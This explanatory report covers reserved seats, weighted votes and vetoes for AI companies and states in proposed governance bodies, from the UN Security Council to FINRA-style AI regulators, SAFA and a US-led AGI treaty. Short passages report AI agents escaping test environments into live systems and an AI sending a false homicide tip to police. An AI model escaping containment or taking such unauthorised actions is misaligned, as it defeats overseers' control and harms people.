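# Reserved seats and vetoes for leading AI developers and states in shared governance bodies

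## What a guaranteed role is, and why AI governance raises the question

A guaranteed role in a governing body is a reserved seat, an enlarged vote or a veto that a named actor, or a defined class of actors, holds without having to win it each time. The best-known examples are the permanent seats of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States on the United Nations Security Council, each of which comes with a veto over substantive decisions. Political scientists have studied similar guarantees in countries where a military government kept some powers when it handed over to an elected one. Guaranteed roles are now also an issue in the governance of advanced AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). There are also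 proposals for an international council built around the United States and China.

A body that tries to govern advanced AI cannot bind the leading developers and states if they are not members, but it may also be unable to bind them if it guarantees them a role.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an organisation that would set international safety standards for advanced models and might also monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues think it may be important that its rules reach countries whose firms are at the frontier. A smaller club of like-minded states would decide faster, but it might find other countries harder to enlist later. They therefore look for ways to worsen the outside option, meaning what an actor can get by staying out of the body or leaving it. Members could receive AI technology or computing power that non-members do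 not. States could also refuse to import AI from countries that the organisation has not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from places without international aviation certification. These inducements probably work best on states that need access to frontier AI. They offer much less to a state that already has the best models, and a say over decisions may be one of the few things other states can offer it.

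The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China argued along these lines when they sponsored the 1945 conference that wrote the United Nations Charter. Their joint statement on voting, which the United Nations reprints in its record of practice under Article 27, said the permanent members "could not be expected" to accept a duty to act on a decision they had not agreed to. It also presented their voting formula as essential to the organisation's existence. These governments stood to gain from the formula, so the statement shows what they demanded but not what they would have settled for. Wang (2025), in *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today's Challenges*, agrees that the veto secured the victors' participation. Wang, who heads a Chinese think tank, also traces the Council's present paralysis to that compromise, citing Russia's vetoes over Ukraine and American vetoes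 over Gaza.

### The forms, from weakest to strongest

- A reserved seat is a place that a body's rules keep for a named actor or for a class of actors. A standards board of nine might keep one chair for frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest current capability. The seat brings information, a chance to speak and one vote, and the other eight members can outvote it.
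- A permanent seat is a reserved seat that a named actor holds with no end date. Wang proposes sixteen of them on the Security Council, for the members of the G20 group of large economies that do not already have one, and he would give none of the sixteen an individual veto. The holder still has one vote but never has to stand for election.
- Weighted voting gives members unequal numbers of votes, for example in proportion to the money they pay in. Suppose one member has 40 votes out of 100 and four others have 15 each. If decisions need 51 votes, the large member needs only one partner, while the small members must all agree before they can pass anything without it.
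- A veto is the power of one member to stop a decision that the others have the votes to take. France can vote down a Security Council resolution that the fourteen other members support.
- Control over appointments is the power to choose or remove the people who decide. Before it left office, Chile's military government named the first board of an autonomous central bank to long terms and appointed about half of the Supreme Court, as Valenzuela (1990) recounts in *Democratic Consolidation*. The holder can get decisions made as well as stopped, and need not be in the room.

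This order is rough, because the details of a rule can move a role up or down. If the body with 100 votes raises its threshold from 51 to 67, the four small members, who have 60 votes between them, can no longer pass anything by themselves, and the large member's weighted vote becomes a veto. Control over appointments is the strongest form only where it covers enough of the seats. The right to name one member out of nine is an indirect reserved seat, and appointees sometimes act independently of whoever named them.

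The value of a veto also depends on the default, which is what happens if the body decides nothing. A developer might, for example, hold a veto on a board that reviews new models. If companies may release a model unless the board objects, the developer can block any objection to its own models. If companies may not release a model until the board approves it, the developer can block its rivals' models but can't use the veto to get its own approved.

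### The Security Council's voting rule

Article 23 of the United Nations Charter gives the Security Council fifteen members and names five of them as permanent. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they cannot be re-elected immediately. Each member has one vote. Under Article 27, a procedural decision needs nine votes from any members, and every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". One permanent member can therefore defeat such a resolution by voting against it. The five permanent members still need votes from at least four elected members to pass anything, and any seven elected members can block a decision by withholding their votes.

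In practice, the rule is looser than its wording. The United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains that a permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to veto it may abstain, and the text passes if it has nine votes in favour. In 2020 the Council adopted resolution 2504 with one permanent member voting for it and the other four abstaining. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an article on Council procedure, counts this as only the fourth such split.

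In other respects the veto is broader than it first appears. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions on peaceful settlement, so a permanent member can still veto enforcement measures against itself. The 1945 sponsors also held that deciding whether a matter was procedural required the permanent members' agreement. Article 25 obliges every member of the United Nations to carry out the Council's decisions, which each of the five permanent members had the power to block.

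The sponsors answered the charge that they were awarding themselves a privilege by pointing to the Council of the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations. Substantive decisions there required unanimity, so every member had a veto. The new formula gave one to only five of the Security Council's eleven members (the Council later grew to fifteen). The sponsors were right that this was fewer vetoes than before, and the comparison also applies to AI. States negotiating an ordinary treaty are in a similar position to the League's members, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. A veto for two or three leading states is a large concession compared with majority voting, but it takes a veto away from everyone else compared with a treaty that any state can refuse.

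### Pacts and reserved domains

In research on the end of authoritarian regimes, a pact is a negotiated agreement in which power holders accept shared rule in return for guarantees. The standard case is Spain after Franco, where moderates in the regime and the opposition agreed first on a reform and later on dismantling the undemocratic parts of the state, as Linz and Stepan describe in *The Implications of Prior Regime Type for Transition Paths and Consolidation Tasks*. They note that pacts range from very democratic to very undemocratic, and warn that even a fair one can shut out new groups if it lasts too long.

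A reserved domain is an area of policy, or a block of offices, that an outgoing regime keeps outside the control of elected government. The armed forces secured such domains in Chile and Myanmar. Valenzuela thinks reserved domains may help a transition to begin, because they assure powerful groups that elected governments will leave their interests alone. He also thinks a country may later have to undo them before its democracy is complete.

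A guaranteed role in AI governance resembles the deals generals negotiate when they leave power, in that both offer a protected position in return for accepting common rules. But the generals hand over the government, whereas a frontier developer that joins a governing body keeps its models, staff and computing power, and may be stronger a year later. If anything, a guarantee to a developer should therefore be harder to take back than one to a departing general.

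### Who leads at the end of 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all American, share the lead among companies, and which of them is ahead depends on the measure. In the last full week of November 2026, Google's models took the first three places in the overall ranking on Arena, a site where users vote blind between models' answers, with a Meta model tied for third. Anthropic's models took the first three places for front-end coding, which means building web pages and interfaces. Both rankings come from *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, although Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, who built the benchmark, rate the model poor at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). The best-placed Chinese model on Arena's overall list,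 Moonshot's Kimi K3, stood 22nd, while Alibaba's Qwen4 Max was ninth for front-end coding. The gap is smaller than the ranks suggest, because Kimi K3 was 39 points behind the leader, which on the standard formula for such scores means users would prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100. Arena measures what users like, so the gap in capability could be wider or narrower. The leading countries are less disputed. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI named the United States and China as the leaders in the Associated Press report *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

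### Companies and states as holders

Companies and governments already sign declarations together. On 9 November 2026, several governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed a joint appeal from Paris for independent assessments of AI models and better reporting of incidents. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions. Signing such a text commits a company or government to little. A guaranteed vote in a body that can bind other people needs a better justification, and companies and states offer different ones.

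A state can claim to represent its population. That claim may be weak, since the UN Charter doesn't regulate how a permanent member of the Security Council chooses its government. But a company can't make it at all, because its directors answer to its owners and the people its models affect have no vote in it. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". An elected leader could be expected to say this, but two days earlier he had spoken by phone with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their own research. Instead of representation, companies can offer the best knowledge of the systems, which they also control directly.

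Valenzuela devised a test for soldiers and elected governments that also helps here. Democracies often take a policy area out of elected hands, as the United States does with its central bank, and he sees no harm in this when recognised representatives of some part of the public negotiate it. He objects when unelected actors extract the arrangement by credibly threatening to destabilise the country, and he counts capitalists as well as the military among such actors. By that test, a legislature that grants a company a seat because it wants the expertise is delegating in the ordinary way, but a seat that a company wins by threatening to move abroad or withhold what it knows looks much more like a reserved domain.

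Companies and states also differ in who can compel them. A government can pass a law that binds every developer on its territory without giving any of them a seat, but no authority can bind the United States or China in that way. The case for offering a guaranteed role in exchange for participation is therefore weaker for companies inside one country than for states. The commercial risk is also greater with companies, because a developer on a standards board would help write the rules for its own competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Companies also merge, fail and change owners far more often than states do, so it would be odd for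 a founding document to give a named company a permanent seat.

Whether a guaranteed role is worth granting depends on three questions. Does it bring in powerful actors who would otherwise have stayed out? Does it entrench them, letting them keep their position after the reason for the role has gone? And does it still work when a company or country without a seat overtakes one that has a seat? A sunset clause, which ends the role on a set date or after a set event without a further vote, would limit entrenchment and make room for newcomers. It would also make the role less attractive to today's leaders, whose agreement the guarantee was supposed to secure.

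## Seats for AI companies in a domestic standards body

Several American proposals from 2026 would give AI companies seats on a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

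### How FINRA works

Thomas explains that under this model, firms must join, the industry funds the body, and the rules legally bind members. FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms, examines them for compliance with those rules and with federal securities law, and registers the people who work for them. A firm that loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA must file each proposed rule change with the SEC, which approves or disapproves it. If the SEC has not decided by its first deadline, it must tell FINRA what grounds for disapproval it is considering and offer a hearing, according to the statute's text on GovInfo. The SEC can also add to or delete from FINRA's rules on its own initiative, although Thomas says it rarely does.

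The law requires brokers to join, so seats are not needed as an incentive. The industry seats instead put people who know the business on the board that approves the rules, and they probably make firms more willing to accept those rules.

Thomas says FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. FINRA has published the same figures, but with the chief executive's seat they add up to 23, and FINRA says the board has 22 seats. FINRA's board page gives 11 public seats, which brings the total to 22 and matches the members listed there.

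| Seats | Number | Who fills them |
|---|---|---|
| Public governors | 11 | The board appoints them |
| Large firms (500 or more registered staff) | 3 | Large firms elect them |
| Mid-size firms (151 to 499) | 1 | Mid-size firms elect the governor |
| Small firms (1 to 150) | 3 | Small firms elect them |
| Floor members, independent dealers and insurance affiliates, investment company affiliates | 1 each | The board appoints them |
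| Chief executive | 1 | Comes with the job |

FINRA's by-laws (*Composition and Qualifications of the Board*) allow 16 to 25 governors and require only that public governors outnumber industry governors. Public governors now outnumber industry governors by one and hold half the seats. The chair, Scott Curtis of the brokerage Raymond James, is an industry governor, though the by-laws give the chair little power beyond presiding.

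The industry seats are reserved for classes of firm rather than individual firms. J.P. Morgan has an executive on the board but no right to keep the seat. Governors serve three-year terms, normally no more than two in a row. A nominating committee proposes candidates for the elected seats, and others can get onto the ballot by petition. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) required signatures from three per cent of the firms entitled to vote, collected within 45 days. The committee nominated nobody for that year's small-firm seat, so candidates could get onto the ballot only by petition.

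### The proposals of June and July 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a framework for federal regulation in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June. Thomas reports that OpenAI saw the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models, as the source of a regulator's core expertise. Google adopted FINRA's structure and called its version a "FARO".

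Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, followed on 14 July with a personal essay that also proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA. The industry would fund it under federal supervision, and its governors would include winners of the Turing Award in computing. He told Axios that the body should be running before the end of the year. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) describes how reviews would work under Google's proposal. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process was shown to work.

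Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Thomas's summary of that report describes an independent regulator for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA and answering to the SEC.

By then, the companies had their own reasons to want a regulator. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. A company that expects more sudden orders may well prefer a regulator with known procedures, even without a seat on it. The companies' support for a FINRA-style body is therefore weak evidence that they needed a guaranteed role to support it.

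### Thomas's design, step by step

Thomas first proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026. By July he thought the other proposals had said too little about the institutional details that would determine whether such a body worked, and he set out his own.

Thomas would require membership of any organisation that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. He concedes that training scale is an imprecise guide to what a model can do, and he wants a capability test to replace it eventually. The threshold determines who pays to comply and who votes on the rules, so existing members would want to set it to their own advantage. For that reason, the supervisor would control it. The supervisor could also designate a company as a member if it had plainly arranged its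 affairs to avoid joining.

Member developers would elect the industry governors together. Thomas rejects one seat per company because a company with its own seat would find it easier to push for rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, and because the board would become too large once it also had enough independent governors. But he accepts that a transitional seat for each founding developer "may be politically necessary". The statute would replace those seats with elected ones once membership passed a set number.

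That trigger is a sunset clause tied to an event, but Thomas gives neither the membership number that would activate it nor a final date. If few new developers reach the frontier, or if existing ones merge, membership might never reach that number and the founders would keep their seats indefinitely. Adding a fixed end date would prevent this, though the founders would presumably resist it.

Elections could also favour the largest companies. With so few voters, three developers that already cooperate might agree on a slate and win most of the industry seats. FINRA reserves seats for small and mid-size firms to guard against a similar problem. Thomas wants the membership criteria to include start-ups so that someone represents their interests, but he reserves no seats for them.

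Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Thomas borrows FINRA's definition of independence, which rules out any material business relationship with a member of the industry. He would stagger their terms, make them longer than four years and let only the board remove a governor. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas relies on the board rather than the supervising agency for independence from party politics. He wants governors who understand AI but are closer in temperament to an activist investor than to an eminent academic.

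Thomas's process for choosing these governors would give the companies more power than their seats suggest. A nominating committee with an independent majority would send candidates to the board, where each would need a majority of the industry governors and, separately, a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto the winner. For the first slate, when there are no sitting independents to vote, the statute would either name the governors or set up a selection committee drawn from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics.

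Thomas wants to find independents whom the industry respects, but the rule also gives the industry governors, as a group, a veto over the people who are supposed to check them. FINRA's industry governors have no such veto, because the whole board appoints its public governors. Thomas doesn't say what happens when the two groups can't agree. If the seat stays empty, industry governors could eliminate the independent majority by rejecting two or three candidates in a row. They would gain much less from blocking if the outgoing governor stayed until a successor won approval.

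Thomas designs the rulemaking process to discourage delay. Technical staff would draft rules, the board would approve them, and the supervisor would have to agree before they took effect. The supervisor could also request a rule on a particular topic by a deadline, and impose its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas modelled these powers on those of two existing regulators. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the body that oversees the electricity grid to propose a standard, but can't impose consequences if the proposal is poor, while the SEC can directly amend the rules of the organisations it oversees. Industry governors who stalled would risk having the supervisor write the rule instead. To stop a politicised supervisor from taking over the drafting, Thomas would limit the subjects on which it could edit rules, require it to give reasons and let courts review disputes.

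Enforcement would work mainly through inspection. Staff who don't design the tests would audit companies on everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment, even if the developer uses them only internally. A company could appeal a finding to the board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court. Thomas expects members to want enforcement because each would like its rivals scrutinised. That seems plausible for rules that are burdensome for some members and easy for others to meet, but much less so for a rule that all of them would find burdensome. For that case, he would let the supervisor enforce rules directly and punish the organisation for neglect.

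A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the standards body, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. Thomas prefers this to charging developers directly because it gives any single developer less leverage over the budget. The statute would set a minimum and maximum charge as a share of spending on computing.

Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would get no vote and no board seat. Thomas argues that foreign nationals could not obtain the security clearances that sensitive cyber and biological testing requires, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules. He points out that foreign companies already list their shares on US exchanges under rules they did not help write. The law would bar cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model until the organisation had certified the version they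 use. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still reach an uncertified version, but business customers are easier to police, and he thinks they account for most use of these models. His treatment of foreign developers assumes that a country with a large market can bind a company without giving it any say, whereas the usual argument for guaranteed roles assumes the opposite.

Only Congress could create all this, but Thomas suggests a way to start sooner. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government sponsor agreements between companies, to shield a voluntary forerunner from competition law. The government could then award contracts to companies that met the forerunner's standards. Developers that joined early would gain an advantage in "setting norms likely to persist" once the body became official. Thomas offers this as a reason to join, but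 it would also entrench the early members by letting them shape rules that later members inherit.

### Seats for allies and public-interest groups

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy published their article with the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Nguyen was formerly chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser of the government's standards institute. They think a FINRA-style body is a reasonable choice, but they would seat different people on it and trust the board less.

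Supporters of a broader board want reserved seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations, mostly for practical reasons. They argue that officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept an American body funded by AI companies as a judge of international standards. The public is also unlikely to trust a body that tests only for the dangers that companies and security agencies fear, and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. A certificate from such a body would be worth little abroad, where American models compete with cheaper ones. The reserved seats would therefore have commercial value even for companies that would rather not share the board.

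Allied seats may conflict less with Thomas's point about security clearances than they seem to. Nguyen and colleagues would separate unclassified ratings from findings that only the developer sees and from classified details of dangerous capabilities, so an allied representative could vote on standards and see the ratings without access to the classified details. Thomas's objection applies more strongly to foreign companies than to friendly governments, which he does not discuss as possible board members.

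The sharper disagreement is over what a board can achieve. Thomas treats its composition as perhaps the most consequential choice in the design. Nguyen and colleagues write that board composition alone "has never delivered" independence, and they warn of "composition drift", in which the outside interests of public governors gradually pull a board away from the public's priorities. They would split the work between separate institutions with separate money:

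- Money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, possibly through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
- Institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. The authors suggest pairing a security research institute such as RAND with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

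They would also tie the companies' funding to access, so that a developer signing a multi-year agreement would have to supply both money and its models, including unreleased ones. Evaluators now see what companies choose to show them, release by release and under non-disclosure agreements. A company may not need a veto if it can withdraw its model from testing, a power that the access requirement addresses and voting rules do not.

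The plan's obvious difficulty is that Nguyen and colleagues don't identify who would supply the neutral funds for specifications. Congress is the natural candidate, but Thomas considers its appropriations unstable, and he estimates that a good AI engineer is paid roughly $1 million a year. His charge on computing power might be a compromise, since no developer would control it, but much of the money would still come from AI companies and so fail Nguyen and colleagues' test.

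### How well public governors resist capture

FINRA's record gives some reason to worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* found that many current and recently departed public governors had joined the board after long careers in the securities industry, and that few were primarily advocates for investors. PIABA is a group of lawyers who act for investors, so it has an interest in the question.

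FINRA's current list partly supports the complaint. The eleven public governors include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a former chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. Four others are former senior regulators. None is listed as representing an investors' advocacy group, although one is general counsel of the Texas teachers' pension fund, which invests for ordinary people.

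This evidence shows who sits on the board, but not whether former brokers vote differently from other public governors. It does show how a definition of independence can allow people from the industry to fill public seats. FINRA asks whether a governor has a material business relationship with a broker now, so a retired executive can pass. The problem could well be worse in AI because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, expertise in testing frontier models has concentrated in private companies. A researcher who had left a leading developer might be among the few people qualified to be an independent governor, and might still own shares in it. A rule for AI would need to cover past employment and shareholdings as well as current business.

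Nguyen and colleagues also compare industry funding with the funding of credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose securities they rated. That arrangement damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits best where a developer chooses and pays its own evaluator, and less well where a single body has a guaranteed income, because the developer can't switch to a more lenient one.

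Thomas replies that every regulatory scheme faces the charge of capture, and that a self-regulatory organisation has unusual means to resist capture: independent governors, a supervisor that can step in and members who watch each other. He grants that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same speed, salaries and expert committees, but says it never has, while it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organisations.

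### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The AI standards body now closest to being established would have no government supervisor. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were discussing a joint body before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called in September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of the month, it was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

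Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, based on The Information's reporting, says that SAFA would write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, decide what qualifications an independent auditor needs and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also define how the companies' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought that CAISI lacked the resources to test them thoroughly.

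The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but the partnership stalled inside the Trump administration. The White House told them to find consensus in the industry before the government got involved. This condition may have unintentionally given other developers an informal veto, since a large company that refuses to agree can delay federal supervision for everyone.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAFA is still modeled on FINRA. But most of what makes FINRA binding comes from the government. Without a statute and a supervisor, developers don't have to join SAFA and can leave if they dislike a decision, and no agency has to approve its rules or has the power to replace them. A board seat would therefore matter more as an inducement to take part than it would in Thomas's design, but it would be worth less because the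 board could bind only companies that chose to stay.

Whatever the voting rules turn out to be, the founders have a large advantage because they choose the first leaders. Their working group reportedly considered Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, who headed the White House science office under President Biden, for chief executive. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Christiano's board seat would probably disqualify him as an independent governor under FINRA's definition, though an adviser might not have to meet it. Several of these people have reputations that don't depend on the companies and might well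 act independently, but a developer that joins later will still have had no say in choosing the first leaders.

The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they appear not to have launched it or published rules for its board, so it is unknown how many seats the founders would keep or for how long. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated their calls for tighter government rules on 30 November.

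### Objections from competition and from Meta

Leading companies that write rules together may write them to keep others out. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. This request drew the "moat digging" warning from Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission. According to Fladgate, Ferguson is concerned that coordination could entrench the few companies already at the frontier.

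Thomas also wants an exemption. In his full design it would cover only safety coordination, under a statute that requires the government to approve every rule, but his voluntary forerunner would have an exemption before Congress passed any such statute. He adds that the costs of taking part are trivial beside the price of the computing power that a frontier model needs. This is a fair answer about fees and staff time, but it doesn't address a rule that happens to suit one company's way of building models and forces a competitor to change its own. Thomas himself notes that the same rule can cost different developers different amounts. SAFA is more exposed to Ferguson's objection than Thomas's organisation is, because it would have no supervisor to reject such a rule. SAFA also plans to set qualifications for auditors. If customers or governments came to expect an audit from someone on its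 list, the founders would influence who could inspect them and their competitors.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, doubts that coordination is needed. He argued in September that AI developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, while the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for failures that hurt the developer itself, such as losing customers' trust, than for failures that mostly harm others. That same month, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed that AI agents had escaped their test environments, in some cases reaching live systems. The developers' incentives had not prevented these escapes, although they may have made them less frequent.

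### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

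The signers agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess them too. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

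These four layers create no shared governing body, so there are no seats to reserve or votes to weigh. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The independent directors sit on each company's board and answer for that company alone. This probably explains why Zuckerberg could call the accord "a significant positive step" while doubting the need for coordination.

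The agreement does contain the beginnings of shared governance, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They also acknowledged that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops. If Congress did so, it might well start from whatever standards the six companies had worked out among themselves, without the independent governors that Thomas wants or the public-interest seats that Nguyen and colleagues want. Developers that had not signed would then be bound by those standards.

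Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* relays the White House's statement, which lists SpaceX instead of xAI, another Elon Musk company. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

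The government has made at least one demand outside the accord's voluntary terms. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, the administration's AI task force responded that companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". The task force offered the companies no role in return. It is unclear whether it could enforce the demand against a company that refused.

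## Seats and vetoes for leading states in proposed international AI bodies

Nobody can compel the United States or China to join an international AI body, so designers of such bodies tend to start with terms that one or both countries might accept. Forethought, a research group, has outlined a project in which the United States and its allies would build very powerful AI together, with the United States holding most of the votes. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want nobody to build superhuman AI until people know how to do it safely, and have drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Governments have so far agreed to much less.

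### An AI project with an American majority

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a short note with a draft treaty attached. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The author calls the note work in progress, has no current plans to continue the research and expects many of the details to be wrong. But governments might set up a joint project quickly if the political mood suddenly changed, and the author thinks a concrete design is easier to criticise and improve before that happens.

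Nine countries would found the project, which the author names "Intelsat for AGI" after an international satellite organisation. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential to that supply, but the author leaves it out to make China more likely to join. China could become an ordinary member but not a founder, because the author presumes that the United States would not accept it as one. The author admits that this list is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions.

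Members would pay into the project and receive equity, and votes would follow equity:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population | Apparently only if they are members |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

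Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them with its own votes. This would give it more power than a veto would. The author considers this necessary for an international project to be feasible, since the most likely alternative is American domination with no votes for other countries.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These decisions include what goals and limits to give the AI, when to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights (the numbers needed to run it). The United States would need five other founders to agree, and any four founders could block a decision. The United States could also block one by itself, because everyone else combined would hold at most 48% of the votes.

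The draft treaty lists more major decisions, including choosing the company that builds the AI, excluding a would-be member and amending the treaty. But it requires only two-thirds of the votes for these decisions and omits the founders' separate approval. If only the founders had votes at first, the United States would hold 52 of the 67 votes, more than two-thirds, and could make even major decisions without its allies. The omission is probably an oversight, since the author wants meaningful limits on American power over these decisions, but a government that copied the treaty text would lose the most important limit.

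The draft treaty invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to buy equity in the project and share in the profits, but they would have no vote. Only countries that had supplied more than 1% of the investment would have representatives on the board of governors. The author thinks keeping companies off the board would make the project more legitimate and easier for governments to accept.

The project would instead hire one or more leading developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, as contractors to build the AI. Member countries would forbid training runs above 10²⁷ floating-point operations unless the project approved them, so a developer that lost the contract could hardly keep competing at the frontier. Developers would have no formal say over rules that could end their main business, whereas Thomas would let them elect part of the board that regulates them. The company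 that won the contract would still have much informal influence, because it would know more about the AI than the governors.

Countries outside the project could remain in good standing if they did not attack members or train very large models without permission. Those in good standing would receive part of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. This would make staying outside less attractive, much as Ho and colleagues suggest. But the United States would have a veto over who counted as in good standing, because the draft treaty makes that a major decision.

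Voting rules would offer the allies little protection if the United States took over the data centres on its territory, which would hold half of the project's computing power. The proposal therefore adds physical safeguards. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These safeguards might give small countries far more power than their votes do. The proposal does not specify how many governments would have to agree to use the kill switches, but if one were enough, New Zealand, for example, could shut down a data centre in Texas.

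The treaty's terms would be temporary. Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner, and an expert committee could decide when AGI had arrived. The draft does not explain how members would agree on the new terms or what would happen if they missed the deadline. If the old terms stayed in force, the United States could keep its 52% by refusing to agree to new ones.

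### How the United States lost its majority in Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that inspired this design, did replace its temporary terms. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces Intelsat's origins to the space race. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company that would work with other countries to set up a global satellite network. COMSAT's board also had reserved seats. Six directors represented telecommunications companies, six represented the general public and the president appointed three.

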